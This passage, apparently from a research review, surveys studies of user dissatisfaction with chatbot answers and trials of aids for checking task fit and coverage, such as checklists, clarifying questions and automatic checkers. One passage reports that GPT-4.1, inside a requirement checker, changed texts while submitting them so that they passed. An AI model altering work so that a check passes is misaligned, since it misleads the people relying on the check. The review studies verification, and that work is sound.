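The studies involved 94 people in total. Most were academics or employees of technology companies, who probably have more practice at checking information than most users. Many of the tools have since been replaced, and invented references and dead links may well be less common now. The findings about how people checked answers are therefore likely to stay relevant longer than those about the specific faults they found.

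The study of researchers' own tasks also can't show what share of faults people notice, because nobody compiled a full list of the faults in the answers. It can't explain the quick decisions not to check either, and it missed most of them. Someone who glances at a list of papers and moves on may have judged it good enough, or may never have considered whether it was.

Asking people about their habits might not fill this gap. Before giving participants a task, Ma and colleagues asked them to rate how closely they stay involved when working with AI, and then the researchers rated what participants actually did. Of the 12 participants with less data science expertise, seven claimed more involvement than they showed, and none claimed less. Part of the difference may be because participants were describing their usual work, while the study gave them an unfamiliar task with a time limit.

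## What users report in surveys and show in conversation records

Some researchers have asked users to report answers that disappointed them, or searched conversation records for signs of dissatisfaction, because observing people at work is slow. In these studies, answers more often disappointed users by missing the request or leaving something out than by being false. But users can only react to faults they notice, so the counts don't show which faults are most common.

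### Complaints about GPT-3.5

For *Understanding Users' Dissatisfaction with ChatGPT Responses* (2024), Kim, Lee and colleagues paid people to look through their last 30 days of ChatGPT conversations and submit some that contained a disappointing answer. For each disappointing answer, participants chose one or more of seven reasons, rated how dissatisfied they were and described what they did about it.

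The team collected 511 disappointing answers from 107 people, then removed unsuitable cases, such as conversations that participants barely remembered or that didn't use GPT-3.5. The remaining 377 answers, from 94 people, all came from a model that is now long out of date.

| Reason for dissatisfaction | Times chosen | Share of all reasons | Average severity (1 to 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Didn't reflect the user's intent, instructions or context | 168 | 32% | 5.56 |
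| Too general, unoriginal or lacking in variety | 107 | 21% | 5.09 |
| Disappointing format, length or tone | 106 | 20% | 6.14 |
| False, outdated or inconsistent | 83 | 16% | 6.52 |
| Refusal, unclear reasoning or unethical content | 58 | 11% | 4.81 to 6.37 |

People could choose several reasons, so the 32% is a share of the 522 reasons chosen. They chose failure to reflect the user's intent for 168 of the 377 answers, or 45%.

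These categories are broader than the layers described earlier. The largest includes both misread requests and broken instructions. The second covers unoriginal answers as well as ones that lacked information, so it doesn't measure omissions alone.

Participants rated inaccuracy as the most severe problem, but only its difference from shallow content was statistically significant. The study therefore doesn't show that people mind a false answer more than a misread request.

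### What complaint counts leave out

The number of complaints about a fault depends on how often it occurs and how often users notice it. In Kim and colleagues' data, complaints about misread intent were twice as common as complaints about inaccuracy. The two faults would have been equally common if users were twice as likely to notice a misread request as a false statement.

A larger difference in detection would reverse the order. Suppose users noticed 60% of misread requests but only 15% of false answers. The 168 complaints about intent would then imply 280 misread requests, and the 83 about inaccuracy about 550 false answers. These rates are invented, but a gap in this direction is plausible because users know what they wanted, and the crowd workers in Łajewska and colleagues' experiment could barely tell true answers from false ones.

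Complaints about incomplete answers probably mostly concern content that users had asked for or already knew about.

Participants who said they knew a lot about language models complained more often about inaccuracy than those who said they knew little (17% of reasons against 12%), and less often about shallow content (18% against 27%). This fits the idea that knowledge helps people notice errors, but participants reported their knowledge of language models, not of the conversation's subject. The two groups may also have used ChatGPT for different tasks.

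The study's design may also have raised the number of complaints. Participants read descriptions of the seven reasons before searching their history, so they may have recognised faults they had overlooked. They also earned £0.75 for each additional answer they reported from the same conversation, which gave them a reason to report minor faults.

### What users do about a bad answer

Kim and colleagues also sorted participants' responses to the disappointing answers.

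| What the user did | Share of responses | Average effectiveness (1 to 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Specified the request more fully | 38% | 6.04 |
| Nothing | 34% | |
| Pointed out or corrected an error | 15% | 4.19 |
| Repeated or slightly rephrased the request | 9% | 4.04 |
| Changed the task or split it up | 3% | 5.17 |

Adding detail to the request worked best among the common tactics. A user unhappy with a dinner suggestion might say they want something healthy with tomatoes, or that they are expecting a guest. Requesting a change in format, such as a shorter answer, also tended to work well.

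The users who did nothing included those who ended the conversation. One participant left because "there was no common understanding" and they didn't want to explain themselves further. Others may have solved the problem elsewhere, which the conversation wouldn't show.

Most dissatisfactions remained unresolved, but the paper's figures for how many are inconsistent. It reports 72%, which the abstract presents as the failure rate among people who tried a tactic, but the main text includes those who did nothing. The main text also reports that 66% tried something and that 58% of those attempts succeeded, which would leave 62% of dissatisfactions unresolved.

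### Students reporting their own failures

In *MonitrLLM*, Ojewale, Encarnación and colleagues (2026) gave 26 college students a browser extension for reporting their ChatGPT conversations over two weeks. The students shared each conversation and described what they were trying to do and how it went. The researchers counted a failure only if a student's note or rating suggested that the conversation hadn't met their goal.

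By this standard, 45 of 194 conversations failed. The model misinterpreted the request in 15 of the failures (33%) and made a factual error in 7 (16%). These shares are almost identical to those from the GPT-3.5 study, but the categories differ and the numbers are small, so the match is probably a coincidence. The researchers had no separate category for incomplete answers.

Students rated conversations with misinterpretations 2.80 out of 5 on average, and those with factual errors 3.57. This is the reverse of the severity ratings in the earlier study. Ojewale and colleagues suggest that students only partly detected some of the errors, and regard the count of seven as a lower bound. With so few cases, the difference could also be due to chance.

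The students noted failures that were hard to see in the conversations themselves. One student sent 16 follow-up messages and rated the conversation 4 out of 5, but noted that the responses weren't accurate "about 10% of the time". Another noticed that some section numbers came from an older edition of a text, the same kind of fault as in the invented leave-policy example. This student could catch it because they knew or had looked up the current numbering.

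Students chose which conversations to report, so the 23% failure rate does not estimate how often answers fail in ordinary use. The rate also excludes faults that students missed, since they would have reported those conversations as successes.

### How rarely users say what is wrong

Conversation records don't depend on users' memories or on paid participants, but most users don't explain their dissatisfaction. *UXBench* (Hong, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) looked for six signs of dissatisfaction in 40,000 sessions with a widely used Chinese AI assistant.

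| Sign of dissatisfaction | Times found |
|---|---|
| Repeating the request | 10,337 |
| Rephrasing the request | 4,773 |
| Replying too quickly to have read the answer properly | 756 |
| Complaining | 199 |
| Dismissing the answer | 187 |
| Pressing the "dislike" button | 65 |

Users repeated or rephrased a request more than 30 times as often as they complained, dismissed an answer or pressed the dislike button. A developer who counted only dislikes would miss most possible signs of dissatisfaction. Some users who repeated a request may just have wanted another version, though. Even when repetition does reflect dissatisfaction, it doesn't show whether the answer was off target, incomplete or false.

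Feedback looks much more common if researchers also count polite requests for improvement. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, read 109 conversations from two public collections and labelled every user message after the first. In longer conversations, more than half of the later messages contained feedback, and little of it was praise. A typical example is "Could you label y-axis in this plot?", which points out something missing without criticizing the answer.

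The labels describe whether users respond by rephrasing, saying that something is wrong, correcting it or asking for missing information. They don't separate answers that misread the request from answers that are false, since a user might correct either.

Automated searches can also miss a lot of feedback. When Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o mini label whole conversations, it found only 36% of the messages that people had marked as feedback, even with an improved prompt. GPT-4o mini is an old model, but feedback counts from large collections still depend heavily on the tool that produced them.

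*Beyond Fluent Responses* (2026) reuses English conversations from the GPT-3.5 study. It labels a message as dissatisfied, regardless of its wording, if the message directly follows an answer that the user had reported. About 18% of 824 messages met this definition. That share would be lower in ordinary use, because participants had picked these conversations for their disappointing answers.

### Off target, incomplete or false

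Three of the studies sorted faults finely enough to compare false answers with those that missed the request.

| Study | Who identified the reason | Missed the request | Incomplete or shallow | False |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Users | 32% | 21% | 16% |
| Ojewale and colleagues | Researchers, using students' notes | 33% | No category | 16% |
| Hong and colleagues, *UXBench* | An AI model, with human checks | 12% | 25% | 11% |

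The last row covers 1,000 answers that received negative feedback. Their most common fault was excessive length, at 34%. Crowd raters, by contrast, tended to give longer answers higher scores. People using an assistant for everyday questions may have less patience than paid raters, but length is also an easy fault for an AI model to detect when identifying the cause of negative feedback.

A developer who shortens answers to please users could also easily create more omissions, which users would be less likely to notice than excessive length.

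Claude Opus 4.7 inferred the reasons in the table from the conversations, as the users hadn't stated them. Its explanations of why users were unhappy deserve some caution, because people find it hard to tell whether a user was unhappy at all. Three people with customer service experience judged whether answers had received good or bad feedback, and they were right only 66% to 74% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

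*UXBench Pro* (Hong, Lei and colleagues, 2026) studied another 1,000 cases from more than 71,000 sessions with explicit negative feedback. Excessive length, misread intent and incompleteness accounted for 63.8% of them, and factual errors for 6.8%. Length and formatting together accounted for 34.7%, so misread intent and incompleteness must have accounted for at least 29%.

The team removed cases where the request seemed ambiguous or unanswerable, then balanced the types of task, so the figures describe a selected set of failures, not everything that users disliked. Users complained explicitly in only 11.5% of the cases and tried to get a better answer in 39.7%.

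Seven newer assistants, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, then answered the same requests. An AI judge trained on users' preferences rated 43% of the new answers satisfactory. The rate was 55% when the original answer had a factual error, 53% when it misread the user's intent and 33% when it was too long. Hong and colleagues conclude that assistants repair factual errors more reliably than other common faults. But they did not check facts with external tools, so the judge may have accepted some answers that replaced one error with another.

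### When the request was unclear or changed

A user's complaint doesn't always mean the system misread the request. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, extracted negative feedback from real conversations and had an AI model decide whether it would apply to anyone asking the same question. The model decided that only 47.9% of the feedback would. In the paper's example of feedback that wouldn't, a user asks for a pasta recipe and only later says it should be vegan. A human reviewer agreed with 86% of the model's decisions in a sample of 165.

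About half of what looks like criticism may therefore express a personal preference or a new requirement.

See and Manning (2021), in *Understanding and predicting user dissatisfaction in a neural generative chatbot*, studied a chatbot that made conversation with users of Amazon's Alexa. They found that unclear messages from users were a major source of errors, such as ignoring what the user had said or making things up, but the chatbot often reasoned badly even when the message was clear. Users tended to express dissatisfaction when it made errors, though some kinds of dissatisfaction also depended on their attitudes and on earlier complaints that it hadn't addressed.

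Poor prompts don't seem to be the main reason for negative feedback in more recent text conversations. Liu and colleagues found that prompts that led to negative feedback were slightly worse than average in one collection but not in the other. Users may also blame themselves too readily, as some did in the think-aloud sessions, and rewrite the prompt instead of complaining.

Models seem to repair an answer better when they are told what is wrong with it. Don-Yehiya and colleagues planted faults in good answers and asked models to improve them, with or without feedback. One type of fault was a crucial omission, such as dropping the condition from a database command so that it deletes every user instead of only inactive ones.

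| Answers to repair | Model | Fixed without feedback | Fixed with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted faults | Gemini 3 Flash | 86% | 96% |
| Planted faults | Qwen3 8B | 43% | 78% |
| Real conversations | Gemini 3 Flash | 70% | 89% |
| Real conversations | Qwen3 8B | 26% | 53% |

The results for planted faults are more reliable, because human reviewers mostly agreed with the AI judge about whether a model had fixed the fault. For real conversations, they agreed only slightly more than expected by chance.

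A second AI model may not pick out the repaired answer. The researchers looked at real conversations in which, by their measure, only the version written with feedback had fixed the problem. An AI judge comparing the two versions preferred the repaired one in 34% of Gemini's cases and 54% of Qwen's. A user who knows what was missing is therefore better off checking for it directly than asking another chatbot which version is better.

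### Fewer questions about finished-looking work

Conversation records can also show whether users question an answer. For its AI Fluency Index, Anthropic (2026) analysed 9,830 conversations with Claude from one week in January 2026, all with several exchanges. It looked for 11 behaviours that it considers signs of skilled AI use. The framework it adopted lists 24, but the other 13, such as being honest about AI's role in a piece of work, happen outside the chat.

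In 1,209 of the conversations, Claude produced an *artifact*, such as a document, code or an interactive tool. The table compares these with the other 8,621.

| What the user did | Difference when Claude produced an artifact, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Clarified the goal | +14.7 |
| Specified a format | +14.5 |
| Gave examples | +13.4 |
| Refined the work over several messages | +9.7 |
| Asked Claude to explain its reasoning | −3.1 |
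| Checked facts | −3.7 |
| Identified missing context | −5.2 |

Users who wanted an artifact gave more direction but questioned the result less. This matters for completeness because identifying "missing context" is the behaviour closest to noticing an omission, although the missing context could be something the user forgot to tell Claude.

Anthropic offers three possible explanations. Polished work may look finished, so users see less reason to question it. Artifacts may also involve tasks where appearance or function matters more than facts, such as designing an interface. Or users may test the work elsewhere, for example by running the code or showing a draft to a colleague.

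A fourth possibility is that users who have explained their goal, specified a format and given examples have less missing context to point out. Comparing conversations with equally detailed instructions would help test this, and asking users what they checked outside the chat would test Anthropic's third explanation.

The study has other limits. Its users were probably early adopters, and it recorded only whether a behaviour appeared in a conversation, not how often or how well users did it. It also couldn't detect users silently comparing an answer with what they already knew.

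Across the whole sample, users identified missing context four times as often in conversations where they refined the work as in those where they accepted the first answer. Anthropic therefore advises people to treat the first answer as a starting point. But the comparison can't show that refining work makes people more critical, because every behaviour has more chances to appear in a longer conversation, and users who notice missing context have a reason to write again.

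Among the students in Ojewale and colleagues' study, conversations with follow-up messages failed more often than single exchanges (30% against 12%). The researchers treat follow-ups as a sign of difficulty, while Anthropic treats them as a sign of skill. Both can be right, because a user who notices a bad answer has to do more work to fix it. The reported failure rate for single exchanges may also be too low, since a student who overlooked an omission would have had no reason to send another message or report a failure.

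## Trials of aids for checking task fit and coverage

People miss omissions partly because they have nothing to compare an answer with. An aid can supply a list of the requirements, for example, or show the documents the system found. Researchers have tried aids for every layer, but they have mostly measured whether people could tell true answers from false ones, or how much they liked the tool. They have much less often planted an omission and counted how many people caught it. Some aids made people more willing to accept faulty answers.

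### Clarifying questions

A system can ask about an unclear request before answering it. This is one of the few ways to recover a detail missing from both the request and the answer, such as the sudden onset of the headache in Bean and colleagues' study.

Models often fail to ask clarifying questions. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) reports that they can recognise an ambiguous question and still answer it without asking, and that retrieved text makes them even less likely to ask. Users may well welcome such questions. In *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025), 8 of 10 participants preferred a health chatbot that asked questions for several turns before answering over one that answered first, but their preference doesn't show whether they checked the answers well.

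In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested how such questions affect checking. They gave 180 people three everyday decisions each, such as buying a smart lock. Each decision involved three choices, each combining a stated requirement with a preference that the request left open. For example, the lock had to be in place within a week, but the buyer could install it or hire someone. Half the participants first answered two questions about their preferences. Everyone then saw one answer that met all the requirements and two that each broke one requirement. A faulty answer might suit a buyer who wanted to install the lock themselves but recommend a lock that takes two weeks to arrive.

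| | No questions | Questions first |
|---|---|---|
| Average time reading the answer | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Accepted an answer that met every requirement | 61% | 76% |
| Accepted an answer that broke a requirement | 39% | 52% |
| Described the broken requirement | 38% | 30% |
| Asked for a change to suit a preference | 19% | 11% |

The differences were statistically significant, except in how often people described the fault. Some of the extra acceptance is welcome, because the answers fitted people's preferences better. But acceptance rose almost as much for faulty answers as for good ones. Participants who had answered questions also felt better understood and saw less need to double-check, although they didn't trust the assistant significantly more.

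The effect was strongest on the topics that the assistant had asked about. Participants accepted 60% of answers with a fault on one of those topics and 43% of answers with a fault on the topic it hadn't asked about. Zheng and colleagues suggest that people treat a topic as settled once they have discussed it. People may also look less closely at a paragraph that follows their own preference. The trial can't separate these explanations, but either would give users a reason to recheck the requirements on topics they have just discussed.

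Without the questions, people missed many faults even though conditions were favourable. The requirements stayed on the screen, which had helped Rogers and Norton's listeners detect dodges, and participants had instructions to compare the answer with those requirements.

The researchers assembled the answers from AI-written paragraphs prepared in advance, so the questions couldn't reduce the number of broken requirements, though they might in practice. At these acceptance rates, questions would have to prevent a quarter of faulty answers (1 − 39/52) to keep users from accepting more of them than they would without questions.

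An assistant can also ask too many clarifying questions. In tests with simulated users, *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely* (2026) found that having the assistant ask clarifying questions cut wrong assumptions by about two-thirds on one set of ambiguous questions. But conversations became more than twice as long, often with repeated or irrelevant questions, and accuracy fell from 63% to 60%.

A model may also fail to act on the user's reply. *Clarification Is Not Correction* (2026) tests whether models abandon their first interpretation once the user has resolved an ambiguity. In one failure it describes, a model keeps writing for the original audience after the user has named a different one.

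### Restatements and plans that users can correct

A system can state how it understands the task, instead of asking questions, and let the user correct it before the work begins. In the sessions that Visani Scozzi and colleagues observed, the restatement came at the top of a finished answer, when it was too late to correct, and it made the rest of the answer look relevant. If users have to approve the restatement before the work begins, they have a reason to compare it with what they want.

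*NeuroSync* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested a programming system that shows users a diagram of the tasks it has inferred from their request and lets them edit the diagram before it writes any code. Twelve postgraduates with little programming experience did one task with this system and another with an ordinary chat version. On average, they rated how well the code matched their intentions at 6.67 out of 7 with the diagram system and 4.08 with the chat version. They also reported a lower workload with the diagram system.

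The trial therefore measured only users' perception of task fit. The researchers planted no misreadings of the task, so the ratings can't show how often users would catch one. They also chose not to test a read-only diagram, because they regard viewing and editing as one mechanism. As a result, it is unclear how much of the benefit comes from being able to correct the AI's reading of the task.

A larger trial, *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), had less encouraging results. In it, 248 people used an AI agent for six everyday tasks, such as booking a flight or making a payment. About half of them could edit the step-by-step plan before the agent acted. Three of the original plans were good and three were flawed, but many participants trusted the flawed ones too. The trial scored how well trust matched the quality of the plan on a scale from 0 to 1. Group averages ranged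 from 0.03 to 0.27 on the flawed plans and from 0.75 to 0.97 on the good ones.

Editing raised the worst plan's score from 2 to about 2.4 out of 5, but lowered the good plans' scores from 5 to between 4.3 and 4.8. It also made the work more demanding and frustrating.

Two of the tasks show why approving a plan isn't enough. In one, a single step of the plan contained two actions, and the agent carried out only one. A user could have found everything in that plan and still received incomplete work. In the other, the plan was correct, but the agent often chose an itinerary that didn't fit the request. When it acted alone, 3% to 6% of the results were correct, compared with 22% to 23% when users could step in as it worked. The agent's model is now old, so these rates are weak evidence about current systems.

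### Requirement checklists

A checklist turns a request into separate yes-or-no questions. In *IF-RewardBench* (2026), a test of AI judges, people correct AI-written checklists. Every item must come from the material provided, which can include earlier messages, and the list must not omit or repeat requirements. Each item should cover one requirement and make sense without the others.

A list that follows these rules covers what the user asked for but may miss other things they need. *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?* (2025) examined the AI-written items that worked well in automatic scoring. About 60% reflected something explicit in the request, while about 30% covered something important that the request didn't mention. A strict list would leave out that 30%, but a looser one requires someone to decide whether each extra item belongs.

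Both papers are about automatic scoring, so they don't show whether a checklist helps a person catch more faults. Sanbonmatsu and colleagues' car experiment suggests it would, because a full list of features made students rate an incompletely described car lower. But Zheng and colleagues' participants had the requirements as bullet points beside the answer and still missed many faults. A list probably helps much more if people go through it item by item.

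For the parental-leave request, the checklist might have seven items. The table applies it first to the original reply, which covered only full-time staff, and then to a revised reply, written after the manager pointed out the failures. The system is still using last year's policy.

| Item | First reply | Revised reply |
|---|---|---|
| Is it a table? | Yes | Yes |
| Does it have ten rows or fewer? | Yes | Yes |
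| Does it cover full-time staff? | Yes | Yes |
| Does it cover part-time staff? | No | Yes |
| Does it compare the two groups? | No | Yes |
| Does it say whether anything changes next April? | No | Yes ("no change") |
| Does it use the attached policy? | Can't tell | Can't tell |

The checklist exposes three failures in the first reply within a minute or two. The revised reply passes those items, but its statement about April is false. The manager could reword the item as "Is the April change right?", but would then have to open the current policy to answer it. The last item would also lead the manager to check the policy, unless the manager decided that six out of seven was good enough.

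A list based on the request also can't cover a need the manager didn't think of. Suppose the current policy grants the two extra weeks only to parents of children born after 1 April. The manager would need to know this to advise someone whose baby is due in March, but the list has no item for it.

### Automatic checkers

Su and colleagues published a checker in January 2026 that can do part of this work. An AI model first lists the requirements and writes a logical formula showing how they combine. It then sorts them into those that a program can test, such as a word count, and those that need judgement, such as tone. The model writes a short program to test each requirement of the first kind, and an AI model assesses each of the second. A logic solver combines the results, and the checker reports which requirements the text broke.

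The checker, running on GPT-4.1, correctly classified 95% of 820 texts as compliant or non-compliant. The same model's accuracy was 57% with a standard prompt and 84% with a version of the checker that used the formula but no programs. The programs therefore accounted for 11 of the 38 percentage points gained over the standard prompt.

The remaining mistakes came from the steps done by the AI model. The checker wrongly passed 23 texts because GPT-4.1 changed them when submitting them for checking, and the changed versions met the requirements. It wrongly rejected 18 others. In 12 of these, the model wrongly assessed a requirement that needs judgement, and in one it made up a requirement.

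The 95% probably overstates how well the checker would do on everyday requests. Only two kinds of requirement in the test, topic and tone, needed judgement, and Su and colleagues chose them because they are among the least subjective. The checker also needs a capable model. With GPT-4o mini, it accepted only about a quarter of the compliant texts. That model often used a program to check requirements that needed judgement, for instance by searching for the word "education" to decide whether a text was about education. A similar search for "part-time" would pass a table whose only mention of part-time staff was that they were excluded.

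Reporting which requirement a text broke helps a model fix it. Su and colleagues tested nine instructions that GPT-4.1 had failed to follow. When the model was given the checker's explanation, it passed the checker on all nine, each in fewer than five rounds. When it was told only that the text had failed, it still hadn't fixed three of the nine after 15 rounds.

This trial measured instruction following and had no human users. It didn't test coverage beyond the stated requirements.

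### Showing the evidence before the answer

None of these aids can show the manager which edition of the policy the system used, but a system that displays the material it retrieved could. *VArify* (Lee, Lam and colleagues, 2026) describes one built for food scientists. It answers questions from a database of links between foods, chemicals and diseases, which software extracted from more than 155,000 scientific papers.

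VArify breaks a question into sub-questions and looks up each one. It then shows a summary of what it found, with a diagram of the links. Users must tick a box confirming that they have reviewed this evidence before they can see the answer. They can also open the sentence behind a link, delete an irrelevant sub-question, correct a misidentified term and run the search again.

The designers chose this order after watching five people use an ordinary chat window with tables of evidence. The participants tended to read the answer first and then look for evidence that matched it, which is a poor way to find what the answer left out.

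Six people with food-science experience then used VArify for three questions each. One wondered why a search on heart disease had found so little and discovered that the system had looked up "pulmonary heart disease", a narrower condition. After the participant corrected the term, the system found more. The same participant doubted a link between blueberries and a chemical called curcumin. The source described an experiment in which researchers injected curcumin into blueberries.

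These are good examples of people catching poor source fit and thin coverage, faults that a finished answer might not have revealed. But the study had no comparison group and no planted errors in these sessions, so it can't show that VArify helps people catch more. The order also didn't suit everyone. Two of the six sometimes overlooked the tick box, and one of them found the delay confusing.

Lee and colleagues didn't measure time or workload, so their results don't show whether the extra things to inspect reduce the effort of checking or just move it elsewhere. Correcting one search term may save a user from checking a whole answer based on the wrong disease, but if the search was already fine, reviewing the evidence is extra work. A future trial would need to record the total time users take to reach an acceptable answer, including time spent reviewing searches that had no faults.

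The evidence summary could also mislead, since an AI model writes it and may leave things out. Lee and colleagues also note that if the search misses something the user doesn't know about, nothing on the screen reveals the gap. The participants who recognised that the results were thin already knew the field, and the manager might not know it.

### Stating what is missing

The simplest aid to coverage would be a note on what the system couldn't find or didn't cover. In the archive case described earlier, such a note was enough for automated checkers to reject a wrong total. It might help people too, but that case involved no human readers. It works only for gaps the system can detect, such as search results it hasn't displayed.

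*COVERAGE-TRACE* (2026) tests a way to detect omissions in summaries automatically. The method keeps the summary fixed, changes a fact in the source and measures how much the summary's probability under a language model falls. If it falls only a little, the summary has probably left the fact out, since changing a fact the summary relies on should make it a worse fit. The method could identify omissions with four different models, but its results depended partly on how the source was worded. It also doesn't determine what a complete summary needs, because someone has to choose which facts to test.

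Another approach is to have an AI model criticise the answer. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI trained models to write short critiques of summaries that each focused on one aspect of a text. In one example, a summary described a story as set in a medieval kingdom but omitted that the setting is a video game, and the critique was that it should mention this.

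People who saw such critiques found about 50% more flaws than people who didn't. With summaries written to be misleading, they were also about 50% more likely to find the intended flaw. But the main results include flaws of all kinds, so they don't show how much the critiques helped people find omissions.

Most of the flaws that assisted people reported came directly from the AI's critiques. They took about as many flaws from the AI as unassisted people found in total, which implies that they contributed only about half as many of their own. They may have looked less carefully, or the AI may have pointed out flaws that they would otherwise have found.

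Later work suggests that omissions are harder to catch. Fox and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which AI models reviewed answer keys with planted defects. A single reviewer caught inserted items six to seven times as often as omitted ones. The proposed explanation is that a reviewer can only check items it can name, and a source document can supply those items. So the manager would do better to ask an AI to list every parental-leave rule in the current policy, and then compare that list with the table, than to ask whether the table is complete.

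More criticism also takes time to assess, because a user given a list of possible omissions still has to decide which ones matter. *More Criticism Does Not Make a Better Review* (2026) describes a large randomised trial at ICLR 2025, a machine learning conference, in which AI feedback led peer reviewers to revise their reports. It also describes a study in which scientists assessed individual criticisms of papers from Nature journals. The AI reviewers raised issues that human reviewers had missed, but they often repeated one another and overemphasised minor points.

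### Aids tested only on correctness

Many trials of checking aids provide no direct evidence about task fit or coverage. For example, in *Exploring User Behavior and Validation Proficiency in Assessing Responses* (Huang and Hong, 2025), 15 people judged ChatGPT's answers to 30 yes-or-no questions about Alzheimer's disease. Two of the answers were wrong. Participants first judged all 30 answers without help, then judged them again with ten Google results beside each one.

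| | Without search results | With search results |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers accepted, out of 28 | 19.6 | 21.7 |
| Wrong answers accepted, out of 2 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Average time per question | 39 seconds | 82 seconds |

The search results made people more willing to accept both right and wrong answers. The increase for wrong answers narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.052). Only two answers were wrong, so this result depends heavily on those two questions. Overall, people made about 1.6 more correct judgements out of 30 and spent about 22 more minutes. Seeing the same questions twice may also have affected their second judgements.

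Explanations don't necessarily help either. Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, study *error verifiability*, which is how well an AI's explanation helps readers tell whether its answer is right. They sort answers into four groups, according to whether the answer is right and whether a reader judges it correctly without the explanation. Their measure is the average, across the four groups, of the share of correct judgements that readers make with the explanation:

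balanced verifiability = (v₁ + v₂ + v₃ + v₄) ÷ 4

Giving each group equal weight matters because most answers may be right. If a model is right 90% of the time, a reader who accepts every answer will also be right 90% of the time, but will score only 0.5 on this measure because two of the four groups contain only wrong answers.

In a test with 19 undergraduates, explanations made no clear difference to how accurately the students judged maths answers. They judged 83.6% correctly without an explanation and 80.9% with one, a gap of about four judgements out of 152. The other results come from AI raters. Among seven models, the most accurate tended to give explanations that were less useful for checking, mainly because their explanations for wrong answers were more convincing.

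Simplifying the explanations or giving them more structure didn't reliably help, but adding information from elsewhere did. The added information was disagreements with the model's other attempts at the same problem for maths, and warnings on claims that a stronger model had checked and found doubtful for factual questions. The gains were modest, about 0.02 to 0.09 on the 0-to-1 scale.

Researchers could use the same measure for coverage by replacing right and wrong answers with complete and incomplete ones. Outside information would probably matter even more for judging coverage, since an explanation based on the same material as the answer can easily have the same gaps.

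Two trials of interactive explanations also focus on correctness. *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (2025) planted errors in solutions to school maths problems and tested 129 students. *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) let people correct the model's reasoning. It measured how often they correctly judged whether an answer was right, and how often their feedback turned a wrong answer into a right one. The second measure would also suit omissions, because users want missing content added as well as identified.

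### Time, shared mistakes and false reassurance

One objection to all these aids is that they take time, which may cancel out the benefit of using AI. Whether a check is worthwhile depends on the chance of a fault (p), the chance that the check finds it (d) and the time the fault would otherwise cost (C). A check that takes time t pays off on average if:

p × d × C > t

If one answer in five has a fault and a two-minute checklist catches half of the faults, users spend an average of 20 minutes checking for each fault they catch. The checklist is therefore worth using if an uncaught fault would waste more than 20 minutes. That is probably true of a leave table that goes out to staff, but not of a dinner suggestion.

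*New framework verifies AI-generated chatbot answers* (Fransen, 2026) describes a system that checks a support chatbot's replies for the Dutch company AFAS. By one estimate, it could save up to 15,000 working hours a year on simple queries. The system checks correctness, but Fransen notes that an answer that appears correct may still miss crucial nuances. Staff who skip their own review to save time could therefore let more omissions through.

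Another objection is that a checker may misread the request in the same way as the system it checks. A model that treats "part-time and full-time staff" as "staff" when writing the table may do the same when writing the checklist. Su and colleagues acknowledge this problem with using language models to verify language models. The risk is smaller if the user writes the checklist, or at least compares it with the request before seeing the answer. Listing requirements may also be easier for a model than checking them. GPT-4o mini listed every requirement correctly for 734 of Su and colleagues' 820 instructions, though it did poorly at the later steps. But those instructions stated their requirements explicitly, and real requests often don't.

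Aids may also make people less careful. Zheng and colleagues provide the best evidence for this, and they warn that marking a whole topic as "covered" could make the problem worse. They suggest that systems show which parts of an answer reflect the user's preferences, which requirements the system has checked and which conclusions rest on assumptions. For the manager, "April: no change found in the 2025 edition" would be much more useful than a tick beside "April", because it shows that the system used the wrong source.

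Ending a checklist with an open question such as "Is anything else missing?" may not help much, since a similar line for "all other attributes" did little in Sanbonmatsu and colleagues' experiment. A more promising final step would be to list a few specific things the answer might have left out, preferably taken from the source, and have the user accept or dismiss each one. Zheng and colleagues similarly propose asking users, after the answer, to compare particular parts of it with their requirements. They didn't test this, and it would take a trial with planted omissions to show whether people make the comparison or just click through.
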